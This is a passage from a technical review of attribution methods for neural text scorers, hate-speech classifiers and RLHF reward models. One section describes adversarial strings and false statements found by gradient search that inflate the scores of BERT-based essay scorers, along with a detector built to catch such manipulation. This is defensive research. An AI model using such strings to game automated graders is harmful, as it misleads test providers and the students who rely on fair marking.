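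False statements did not lower the scores either. When the researchers put "the world is flat" at the start of an essay, SkipFlow's score rose from 24 to 25 out of 30, BERT's rose from 21 to 22 and MANN's stayed at 18. SkipFlow also gave 22 out of 30 to an essay of computer-generated nonsense.

The deletion results also provide some support for the attributions. Parekh and colleagues report that removing the 20% of words with the lowest attributions changed MANN's scores by less than 1%, whereas an earlier study had found a 20% drop after removing a similar number of random words. The evidence for SkipFlow is less consistent. Removing the same 20% of words for the same prompt lowered its scores by an average of about 1% of the score range in the 2020 paper and 11% in the 2021 paper. The two papers used separately trained copies of the network, which might explain the gap.

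Parekh and colleagues also found that 31% of an essay's words were enough for SkipFlow to come within one point of its original score, and about 51% were enough for MANN. This is less impressive on prompts with a small score range, because one point is a third of the range on the reading prompts with a maximum of 3, but only 3% on the story-writing prompt, which has a maximum of 30.

Singla and colleagues used gradients to search for short strings of words that would change the score of almost any essay. On one prompt, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay, by half the score range on average. The words found this way received about three times the attribution of ordinary words. This is partly expected, because the search selected words by their gradients, but the rise in scores confirms that the words with high attribution did affect the score.

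The researchers then trained a small network to recognise manipulated essays from the sequence of attributions alone. It classified 94.3% of the test essays correctly, although none of the inserted strings had appeared in its training data. A test provider could use such a detector to select essays for human marking. In a trial at a language testing company, 3 experts and 20 candidates tried to fool the scorer. The study's detectors had an F1 score of 0.89 for most kinds of attack, but only 0.48 for bad grammar and partly copied questions, which also occur in honest essays.

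### Whether the attributions add up to the grade

Both papers say that the attributions add up to the essay's score, so that each one can be read as the points a word earned. Completeness guarantees only that they add up to the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's, so the claim is true only if the scorer gives the baseline zero.

The papers use a baseline of zero vectors because an empty essay should get zero under the marking rules, but a trained network may give it a different score. The scales for two of the eight prompts, 2 to 12 and 1 to 6, do not include zero. A footnote in each paper does use the difference from the baseline.

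The deletion experiments suggest that the error can be large. When Parekh and colleagues removed every word, MANN's scores on the story-writing prompt fell by only about 20% of the range, or 6 points out of 30. An essay with 18 points would keep about 12 with no words left. If the zero-vector baseline also scores 12, the attributions add up to 6. The empty essay and the baseline may not be identical inputs, but MANN still has its stored essays in both cases, which could explain why it gives points to an empty essay.

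A student told that all 18 points came from the words would overestimate their effect threefold. A feedback screen can avoid this by showing the baseline's score as a separate starting amount that the words raise or lower.

### Sentences that affect a teaching score

For long texts, sentences may be easier to interpret than words. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools, divided into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes. An expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers used 4,775 segments for training and 1,230 for testing.

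The study compared two kinds of scorer and used a different method to explain each. Eight fine-tuned networks, including versions of BERT and DeBERTa, turned each sentence in a segment into a vector and combined the vectors into a rating. SHAP then estimated how much each sentence contributed to that rating. Nine prompted language models rated the same segments after seeing examples. In a separate prompt, each model received the transcript and a rating and was asked to list the ten sentences that had influenced the rating most.

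To test the explanations, Bueno and colleagues removed the ten chosen sentences one at a time, starting with the most important, and rescored the transcript after each removal. As a control, they removed random sentences of similar length. The table gives the average fall in the rating per sentence over the ten removals, and the standard deviation of each scorer's ratings on the complete transcripts.

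| Scorer | Chosen by | Chosen sentences | Random sentences | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT-base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.77 |

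Removing the sentences SHAP ranked highest changed BERT-large's rating four times as much as removing random ones. The effect was largest at the start, as it should be with a good ranking. The first removal lowered the rating by 0.080 and the tenth by 0.014.

The two kinds of explanation mostly selected different sentences. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of sentences in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.085, so two lists of ten typically shared one or two sentences. In a segment of 150 sentences, two random lists would share 0.7 on average, so the agreement was not far above chance. Both methods chose mainly the teacher's sentences, but these made up 70% of the transcripts.

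Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the more faithful method, but the result is less clear than that, mainly because the fine-tuned networks had learned so little. The networks' ratings were off from the expert's by 0.96 to 1.00 points on average, and a middling rating given to every segment would have been off by 0.96. DeBERTaV3-large had the lowest error, but its squared error was only 3% below that of a constant guess. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 1.14 for the expert's, so SHAP had hardly any variation to explain.

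A small shift can still matter when a scorer's ratings barely vary. BERT-large's total fall of 0.33 points equals 80% of the standard deviation of its ratings, whereas Qwen3's larger fall of 0.39 points equals only 34%. By this measure, SHAP found sentences that strongly affected BERT-large's ratings. But its ratings could not separate good feedback from bad, so a teacher would learn very little from these sentences. Some of the sentences SHAP chose consisted only of numbers, such as "635."

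Removing the ten sentences that Qwen3 itself chose produced the largest absolute shift in the study, which counts against the general claim that language models cannot identify influential sentences. However, more than a third of the total fall in its rating came from removing the sentence it had ranked least important of the ten. The sentences clearly mattered to the rating as a group, but Qwen3's ranking of them looks unreliable.

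The test may also underestimate good explanations, because it averages rises and falls. Suppose one model correctly picks the sentences that raised a strong segment's rating and those that lowered a weak segment's rating. Removing them lowers the first rating by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, so the average change is zero. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, would avoid this problem.

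The study never applied SHAP to a language model's ratings, so it did not compare the two methods fairly on the same scorer. Removing the language models' chosen sentences from the input of the fine-tuned networks changed the ratings less than removing SHAP's choices. This is unsurprising, because SHAP had access to those networks and the language models did not. The language models were also older open ones with average errors of 1.02 to 1.98 points, and newer models may both rate and explain better.

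### Imitating a scorer with writing features

Highlights can't mark some qualities of an essay, such as its length or organisation, because they have no single location. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, instead measured 61 features of each essay. They built a simpler model, called a surrogate, that predicted the scorer's output from those features, and then explained the surrogate.

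The study used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing prompts for American pupils in grades 6 and 8. For each prompt, the researchers trained one DeBERTa scorer for Expression (content and style) and another for Conventions (grammar and mechanics). The six scorers agreed well with human markers, with quadratic weighted kappa values of 0.78 to 0.89. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones.

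They tried four surrogates and compared them by *R*², the share of the variation in DeBERTa's scores that each reproduced.

| Surrogate | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Features averaged in six groups based on theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Features averaged in groups based on their correlations | 0.26–0.55 |
| A few underlying factors estimated from the features | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest using the individual features | 0.81–0.95 |

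A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. It did best in all six conditions, even though its figures are the only ones that come from essays the surrogate had not seen. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore applied SHAP to it. Choosing the surrogate by accuracy before looking at the explanation is a sensible precaution, because the six theory-based groups would have been easier to understand but would have missed about half of the scorer's behaviour.

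The most important feature in every condition was "cohesion strength". The researchers calculated it from the number of sentences and the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences, although its name suggests a measure of how well connected the writing is. Another prominent feature, "response completeness", depends only on the number of sentences and stops rising at five. The surrogate may therefore have relied heavily on length.

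Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features. The surrogates for Expression gave more weight to vocabulary, and those for Conventions gave more to clause length and sentence control. Qualities named in the marking guidelines accounted for 90 to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12 to 18% for Conventions.

The low figure for Conventions could mean that DeBERTa graded grammar partly by length and general quality. It could also come from the crude grammar measures, which checked only a few patterns of subject-verb agreement, or from the matching of features to the guidelines, which a single researcher did by judgment. Hemenway and Wolfe say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

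Even a surrogate with a high *R*² can rely on different features from the scorer. Suppose a scorer responds only to grammatical errors, and pupils who make few errors also tend to write more. A surrogate with a poor measure of errors and a good measure of length would predict the scores from length. Its predictions could be accurate, and SHAP would correctly attribute them to length, even though the scorer did not use length.

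The surrogate is also less reliable for individual essays than its *R*² might suggest. At an *R*² of 0.95, the typical error is 22% of the standard deviation of DeBERTa's scores, and at 0.81 it is 44%. If the standard deviation is one point, the error is 0.2 to 0.4 points, enough to move many essays across a grade boundary.

The two traits may overlap because of how such scorers work internally. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested whether language models treat grammar, vocabulary and other marking criteria separately. They took good answers from an English test for university students in Taiwan and had a language model worsen each answer in one respect. They then compared a model's internal activations for the original and worsened answers to find a direction for each criterion, which they could add to the activations while the model scored an essay.

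For an answer with worsened grammar, adding the grammar direction should change the score more than adding the vocabulary direction. The grammar direction's advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and none of the ten comparisons with reliable measurements showed a detectable difference. The 25 models had no special training for scoring, so fine-tuned scorers may behave differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that separate scores for grammar and vocabulary reflect separate judgments, even when a surrogate assigns them somewhat different features.

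### Uses for teachers and test developers

A teacher usually wants to explain one grade. Word or sentence attributions suit this better than a surrogate model because they come from the scorer itself and apply to a single essay. They can show, for instance, that most of the credit went to the opening paragraph, but not what the student should write instead. To find that out, the teacher has to run the scorer on a revised draft.

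A test developer cares more about patterns across thousands of essays, which a surrogate summarises in terms from marking guidelines. Its findings can guide experiments on the scorer. To follow up the Conventions result, a developer could add two correct but empty sentences to each essay in one set, and correct the spelling in another without changing the length. If the padding raises DeBERTa's Conventions scores more than the corrections do, the scorer rewards length. If only the corrections raise them, the surrogate was misleading.

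Attention scores can also help teachers without being used to explain grades. Zhang and Litman (2020), in *Automated Topical Component Extraction Using Neural Network Attention Scores*, studied essays in which pupils had to support an argument with evidence from an article. An existing feedback system needed an expert to list the topics and examples that pupils should mention for each article. To build this list automatically, the researchers collected the phrases to which a neural essay scorer gave the most attention, grouped similar ones and kept the words that also appeared in the article.

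Zhang and Litman tested the lists in a simpler scorer that counts pieces of evidence. For one article, the scorer's agreement with human markers was 0.648 with the attention method's list and 0.643 with the expert's list. For the other article, it was 0.622 and 0.609. Lists made by two other automatic methods mostly did worse, but each of those methods used only the essays or only the article, while the attention method used both. Zhang and Litman therefore note that the extra material, rather than the attention weights, might explain the advantage.

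## Attributions used to train models: hate-speech classifiers and reward models

Developers also use attributions during training. If a classifier relies too heavily on a word, they can penalise that word's attribution. If a scorer gives a whole answer a single reward, they can use attributions to divide the reward among the tokens.

### Penalising group names

Hate-speech classifiers often treat the name of a group as hateful in itself. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful. The trained model labelled a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech, apparently because the sentence contained the word "black".

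Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 group words, such as "muslim" and "gay", and measured their importance with a method called sampling and occlusion:

*φ*(*w*) = average of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)]

Here *s* is the logit for hate minus the logit for non-hate, and a padding token replaces the word *w*. Before each comparison, a language model also replaces the neighbouring words with random samples, so the average mostly reflects the word itself rather than its combination with its neighbours. Training then minimises

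ordinary loss + *α* × Σ *φ*(*w*)²

where the sum covers the group words in the text and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

A made-up example shows why the sampling matters. Suppose a classifier adds 2 points to *s* for a group word and another 3 if an insult is next to it. In a post with both, plain occlusion attributes 5 points to the group word. Sampling and occlusion attributes 2.3 if one in ten sampled neighbours is an insult. Once training has removed the 2 points for the word itself, plain occlusion still attributes 3 points to it, so a penalty on that attribution keeps weakening a combination that really does indicate hatred. With sampling and occlusion, the attribution falls to 0.3 and the penalty nearly disappears.

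To count false positives, the researchers ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained group words, assuming that none was hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated most of the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*. The table shows F1 scores on Gab posts and the share of news articles labelled as hate.

| Training | F1, original | False positives, original | F1, repeat | False positives, repeat |
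|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| Group words deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, *α* = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 56.5 | 9.8% |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, *α* = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| Penalty on sampling and occlusion, *α* = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | – | – |

In the original experiment, the stronger penalty more than halved the false positives and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the group words reduced false positives about as much without using attributions, but it lowered F1 by more than four points, mainly because the classifier missed more hateful posts. The attributions therefore helped mainly by preserving the classifier's ability to detect hateful posts.

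The weaker penalty lowered false positives by less in the repeat than in the original (4.1 points compared with 5.4), but it raised F1 by more. Purohit and colleagues did not report results for the stronger penalty on Gab. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowered false positives from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original. In the repeat, they rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, which is within the variation between training runs.

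Kennedy and colleagues also report that the importance of the group words fell after training. This was expected, because training minimised that measure, and a network can learn to keep relying on a word while an attribution method gives it little importance. The test on news articles is better evidence because it measures the classifier's behaviour. "Poisoned" and "blamed" moved into the 20 most important words, which the researchers take as a sign that the network had learned to use context. But "stayed" and "alive" also moved into the top 20, and they have no obvious connection with hatred.

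Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, had earlier used integrated gradients in the same way. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments and penalised the squared difference between a word's attribution and a chosen target. With a target of zero for identity terms, the predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, close to the 0.144 for "I am straight".

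They also tested sentences built from templates that differed only in the identity term. The penalty reduced a measure of how unevenly false positives fell on the different terms from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity term with the same special token reduced it to exactly zero, because the sentences then become identical. But that replacement lowered F1 on ordinary comments from 0.728 to 0.607, whereas the penalty raised it to 0.752.

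The effect was much smaller on real comments that mentioned identity terms, where false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of comments. Training took 30 minutes instead of one, because each update required integrated gradients with 50 points. With 10 points, it took six minutes.

In both studies, lowering an attribution mostly had the intended effect on the output. This is some evidence that the attributions measured real influence, at least for a few words that strongly affected the classifier. It does not show that the values the same methods give to other words are accurate.

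### What preferences teach a reward model

Reward models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. As Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, set out, the usual model of these choices is

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp *r*(*x*, A) / [exp *r*(*x*, A) + exp *r*(*x*, B)]

where *x* is the prompt and *r* is the reward. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that people actually made:

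loss = −log *P*(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If a constant *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt is added to both, every exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. The following two invented reward models therefore fit the preferences equally well:

| | Contribution of prompt | Contribution of answer A | Contribution of answer B | Reward of A | Reward of B |
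|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | −5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

Both models give A a 0.88 probability of being preferred and have a loss of 0.13 if people chose A. An attribution that covers the prompt would assign its words a total of 0 in the first model and −5 in the second. Each attribution could describe its model faithfully, but the difference between them does not reflect anything in the preferences. The constant in a real model depends on the starting weights and other details of training.

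The preferences do determine the difference of 2 between the answers. An attribution of this difference, or of the change in reward when a word of the answer is replaced, has no such arbitrary part. This kind of attribution is also more useful to a developer who wants to know why the model preferred one answer.

### Spreading one reward over many tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, but the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. The training algorithm then has to determine which of several hundred token choices led to the reward. Several methods are meant to make this easier by giving each token its own reward.

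#### Attention weights

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the reward model's attention. They took the weights in its last layer at the final position, averaged them over the heads, and rescaled them to add up to 1 over the answer. Token *t* then receives

*αₜ* × *r*

where *αₜ* is its weight and *r* is the reward of the whole answer. This costs almost nothing, since the reward model computes the weights anyway.

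This formula has the weaknesses of attention described earlier, and its results also depend on the arbitrary constant in the reward score. A token with half the attention in answer A gets 1.5 points from Model 1 and −1 from Model 2. All tokens in an answer also have the same sign, so a helpful sentence and a harmful one in the same answer are both rewarded or both penalised. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the sign problem and suggest DeepLIFT as a possible alternative.

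They compared dividing the reward among tokens by attention with giving the usual single reward at the end and with dividing it equally among all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task | Attention | Equal shares | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

Attention clearly helped for film reviews. For dialogue, splitting the reward equally achieved most of the improvement, so the main benefit came from spreading the reward rather than from the attention weights. The differences for summaries are within the margin of error.

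#### Shapley values

Koo and colleagues replaced attention with SHAP and LIME estimates in April 2025. They passed the values through a softmax before dividing the reward among the tokens, which discards much of what distinguishes Shapley values from attention. For example, Shapley values of 2, 0 and −1 become shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The third token lowered the reward but still receives positive credit when the total reward is positive.

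On dialogue, SHAP alone produced an average test reward of 5.91, compared with 5.94 for the single reward and 6.24 for attention. A mixture of SHAP, LIME and the single reward reached 6.58, with proportions chosen by a search over 25 short training runs. Adding attention to that mixture lowered the result to 5.74. Koo and colleagues suspect that 25 runs were too few to tune so many proportions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the improvement came from the attributions or the search.

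A month later, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, used Shapley values and kept their signs. Their method divides an answer into tokens, phrases or sentences, replaces some of them with blanks, and has the reward model score what remains. It groups neighbouring units to limit the number of runs. In a review that called some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "moving", the method gave "moving" 4.0 points and "sit" −1.8. Dividing the reward by attention instead put much of it on the final full stop.

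The definition sets the value of an empty answer to zero instead of using the model's score for it. This brings back the arbitrary constant *c*(*x*), because the first unit added to the empty answer is credited with all of it. Averaging over all orders gives each of the *n* units *c*(*x*)/*n* of that credit. If answer A has two phrases, each gets 2.5 points less from Model 2 than from Model 1. Subtracting the model's actual reward for an empty answer to the same prompt would remove the constant.

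Cao and colleagues report these average rewards on test prompts:

| Task | Shapley values | Equal shares | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 9.27 | 7.73 | 6.86 |
| Summaries | 4.35 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| Dialogue | 7.31 | 6.17 | 6.93 |

Shapley values did best on all three tasks, by a large margin on summaries. A language model judge rated the resulting summaries above those from attention-based training 60% of the time. But equal shares did worse than the single reward on dialogue, whereas Chan and colleagues had found the opposite with similar models and data. Part of the disagreement may be because Chan and colleagues averaged over training, while Cao and colleagues tested the finished model. A comparison with equal shares in one paper may not carry over to another.

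#### Gradients

Wu and colleagues call their method P2T, short for "process-to-token". It starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. The attribution *Iᵢ* of a token is the gradient-based estimate of replacement described earlier, applied to the reward of the token's step. The token's reward is then

*Rᵢ* = *Rₛ* + *η* × *wᵢ* × *Rₛ*, with *wᵢ* = |*Iᵢ*| / Σ|*Iⱼ*|

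where *Rₛ* is the reward of the whole step, *η* is usually 0.5 and the sum covers all tokens in the step. Each token thus gets the full step reward plus a bonus that depends on its estimated influence. In a wrong step, *Rₛ* is negative and the bonus becomes an extra penalty.

The table applies the formula to an invented correct step with a reward of 1. The last column shows a signed version, in which the bonus becomes a penalty of the same size for tokens with a negative attribution.

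| Token | Attribution | Weight | Reward, unsigned | Reward, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Second | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second token lowered the reward of the step, yet the unsigned formula gives it the second-largest reward.

P2T adds these values to the signal from GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. GRPO normally applies the same signal to every token in an answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding P2T raised accuracy on AIME24, a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students, from 28.8% to 40.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of three or four. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%.

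Unsigned weights averaged 53.8%, compared with 52.6% for signed ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms within a step do not balance, which could distort the signed rewards. Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim that P2T works because it identifies what each token contributed, since the signs of accurate attributions should contain useful information.

### Whether better training is evidence of faithfulness

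Chan et al., Cao et al. and Koo et al. all prove that their methods leave the best possible policy unchanged. The token rewards add up to the original reward or a fixed multiple of it, so the ranking of complete answers stays the same. The proofs show that dividing the reward is safe in principle, but they would also hold for an attribution unrelated to the reward model, such as random shares that add up to 1.

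Experiments with other weights are more informative. Setting *η* to zero in P2T, which gives every token in a step the same reward, produced an average accuracy of 50.6%. Of the total gain of 5.8 points, 2.6 therefore came from scoring the steps and 3.2 from the differences between tokens. This suggests that the weights contain useful information. However, Wu and colleagues' ablations did not test randomly assigned weights or compare the estimates with exact replacement. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of null embedding. It was 50.3% with the end-of-turn marker instead of the padding token, no better than with equal rewards.

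An independent test of P2T found no clear benefit. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base to follow general instructions and compared P2T with plain GRPO and their own method, DATC. They also shuffled DATC's weights within each answer, which kept the same weights but assigned them to the wrong tokens. The first two columns give win rates against reference answers on two benchmarks, and the third gives an average score on conversations.

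| Token weights | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% | 7.70 |
| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% | 7.66 |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% | 7.99 |
| DATC, shuffled | 32.6% | 27.0% | 7.51 |

P2T may have had a disadvantage here, because the reward model scored whole answers rather than steps, and because P2T was a competitor's baseline. Shuffling the weights, the strongest control in these studies, removed DATC's entire gain and did slightly worse than equal weights, so the benefit depends on which tokens get the large weights.

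Even so, a useful weight need not be a faithful attribution. DATC estimates how the reward would change if training made the chosen token more likely, which also depends on how likely the token already was. If the language model had only one alternative, and the chosen word has a reward 1 point higher by the linear estimate, the word's credit before scaling is

2*p*(1 − *p*)²

where *p* is the probability the language model gave the word. At *p* = 0.5, the credit is 0.25. At *p* = 0.99, it is 0.0002, although the word matters just as much to the reward model. For training, this is sensible, since there is little left to learn about a word the model would almost certainly have chosen anyway. As an explanation of the reward, it would be badly wrong.

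Discarding direction also affected DATC and P2T differently. It slightly improved P2T, but when Hu and colleagues kept only the size of DATC's two gradients and ignored whether they pointed the same way, the win rate on AlpacaEval collapsed to 1.5%. Whether a weight helps depends on the training rule that uses it, so success in training cannot establish whether an attribution's sign is right.

Some token weights improve training even though they do not come from the reward model. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to tokens where the language model was uncertain and its probabilities had moved away from those of a reference model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 60% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 50% for a strong existing method. Neither signal alone produced the full gain. The combined weights apparently pick out tokens worth learning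 from, but they do not explain the reward.

### Attributing reward to internal components

A comparison with exact interventions is a more direct test of faithfulness. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, made one in April 2026, though for internal components of reward models rather than words. The final vector of a transformer is the sum of the initial embedding and everything the layers have added to it. Because the head is linear, the reward divides exactly into one contribution per component, plus a constant:

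reward = *w* · (embedding + attention outputs + feed-forward outputs) + *b*

Nadaf then measured the effect of each component by replacing its output for a preferred answer with its output for a rejected answer to the same prompt, and rerunning the rest of the network. For each of two reward models with 64 components, he ranked the components once by the size of their contribution and once by how much the reward changed after the swap.

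| Answers compared on | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean rank correlation | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The contributions did not predict the effects of swapping. On helpfulness, Skywork's last feed-forward network had the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping it barely changed the reward. Swapping the first feed-forward network changed the reward by 30 points.

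A two-layer example shows how an exact sum can mislead in this way. Suppose the first layer adds 1 point to the reward, and the second layer detects the first layer's output and adds 5 more. Their attributed contributions are 1 and 5. Removing the second layer's output lowers the reward by 5, but removing the first layer's output lowers it by 6, because the second layer then adds nothing. The attribution counts only what each layer adds directly, not its influence on later layers. Nadaf also suggests that other components can compensate when a late one changes.

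The evidence is weak because each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. The swaps may also create internal states that never occur in normal use. A change of 30 points is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness, so part of the change could come from disrupting the network rather than from the importance of what was swapped.

The result does not refute P2T either. P2T's gradients pass through every layer, so they include indirect influence, which Nadaf's contributions omit. But they are still only a linear estimate of a large change. Replacing each token in turn in a few hundred answers would show how closely the estimated influences follow the real changes in reward, and whether their signs are right.
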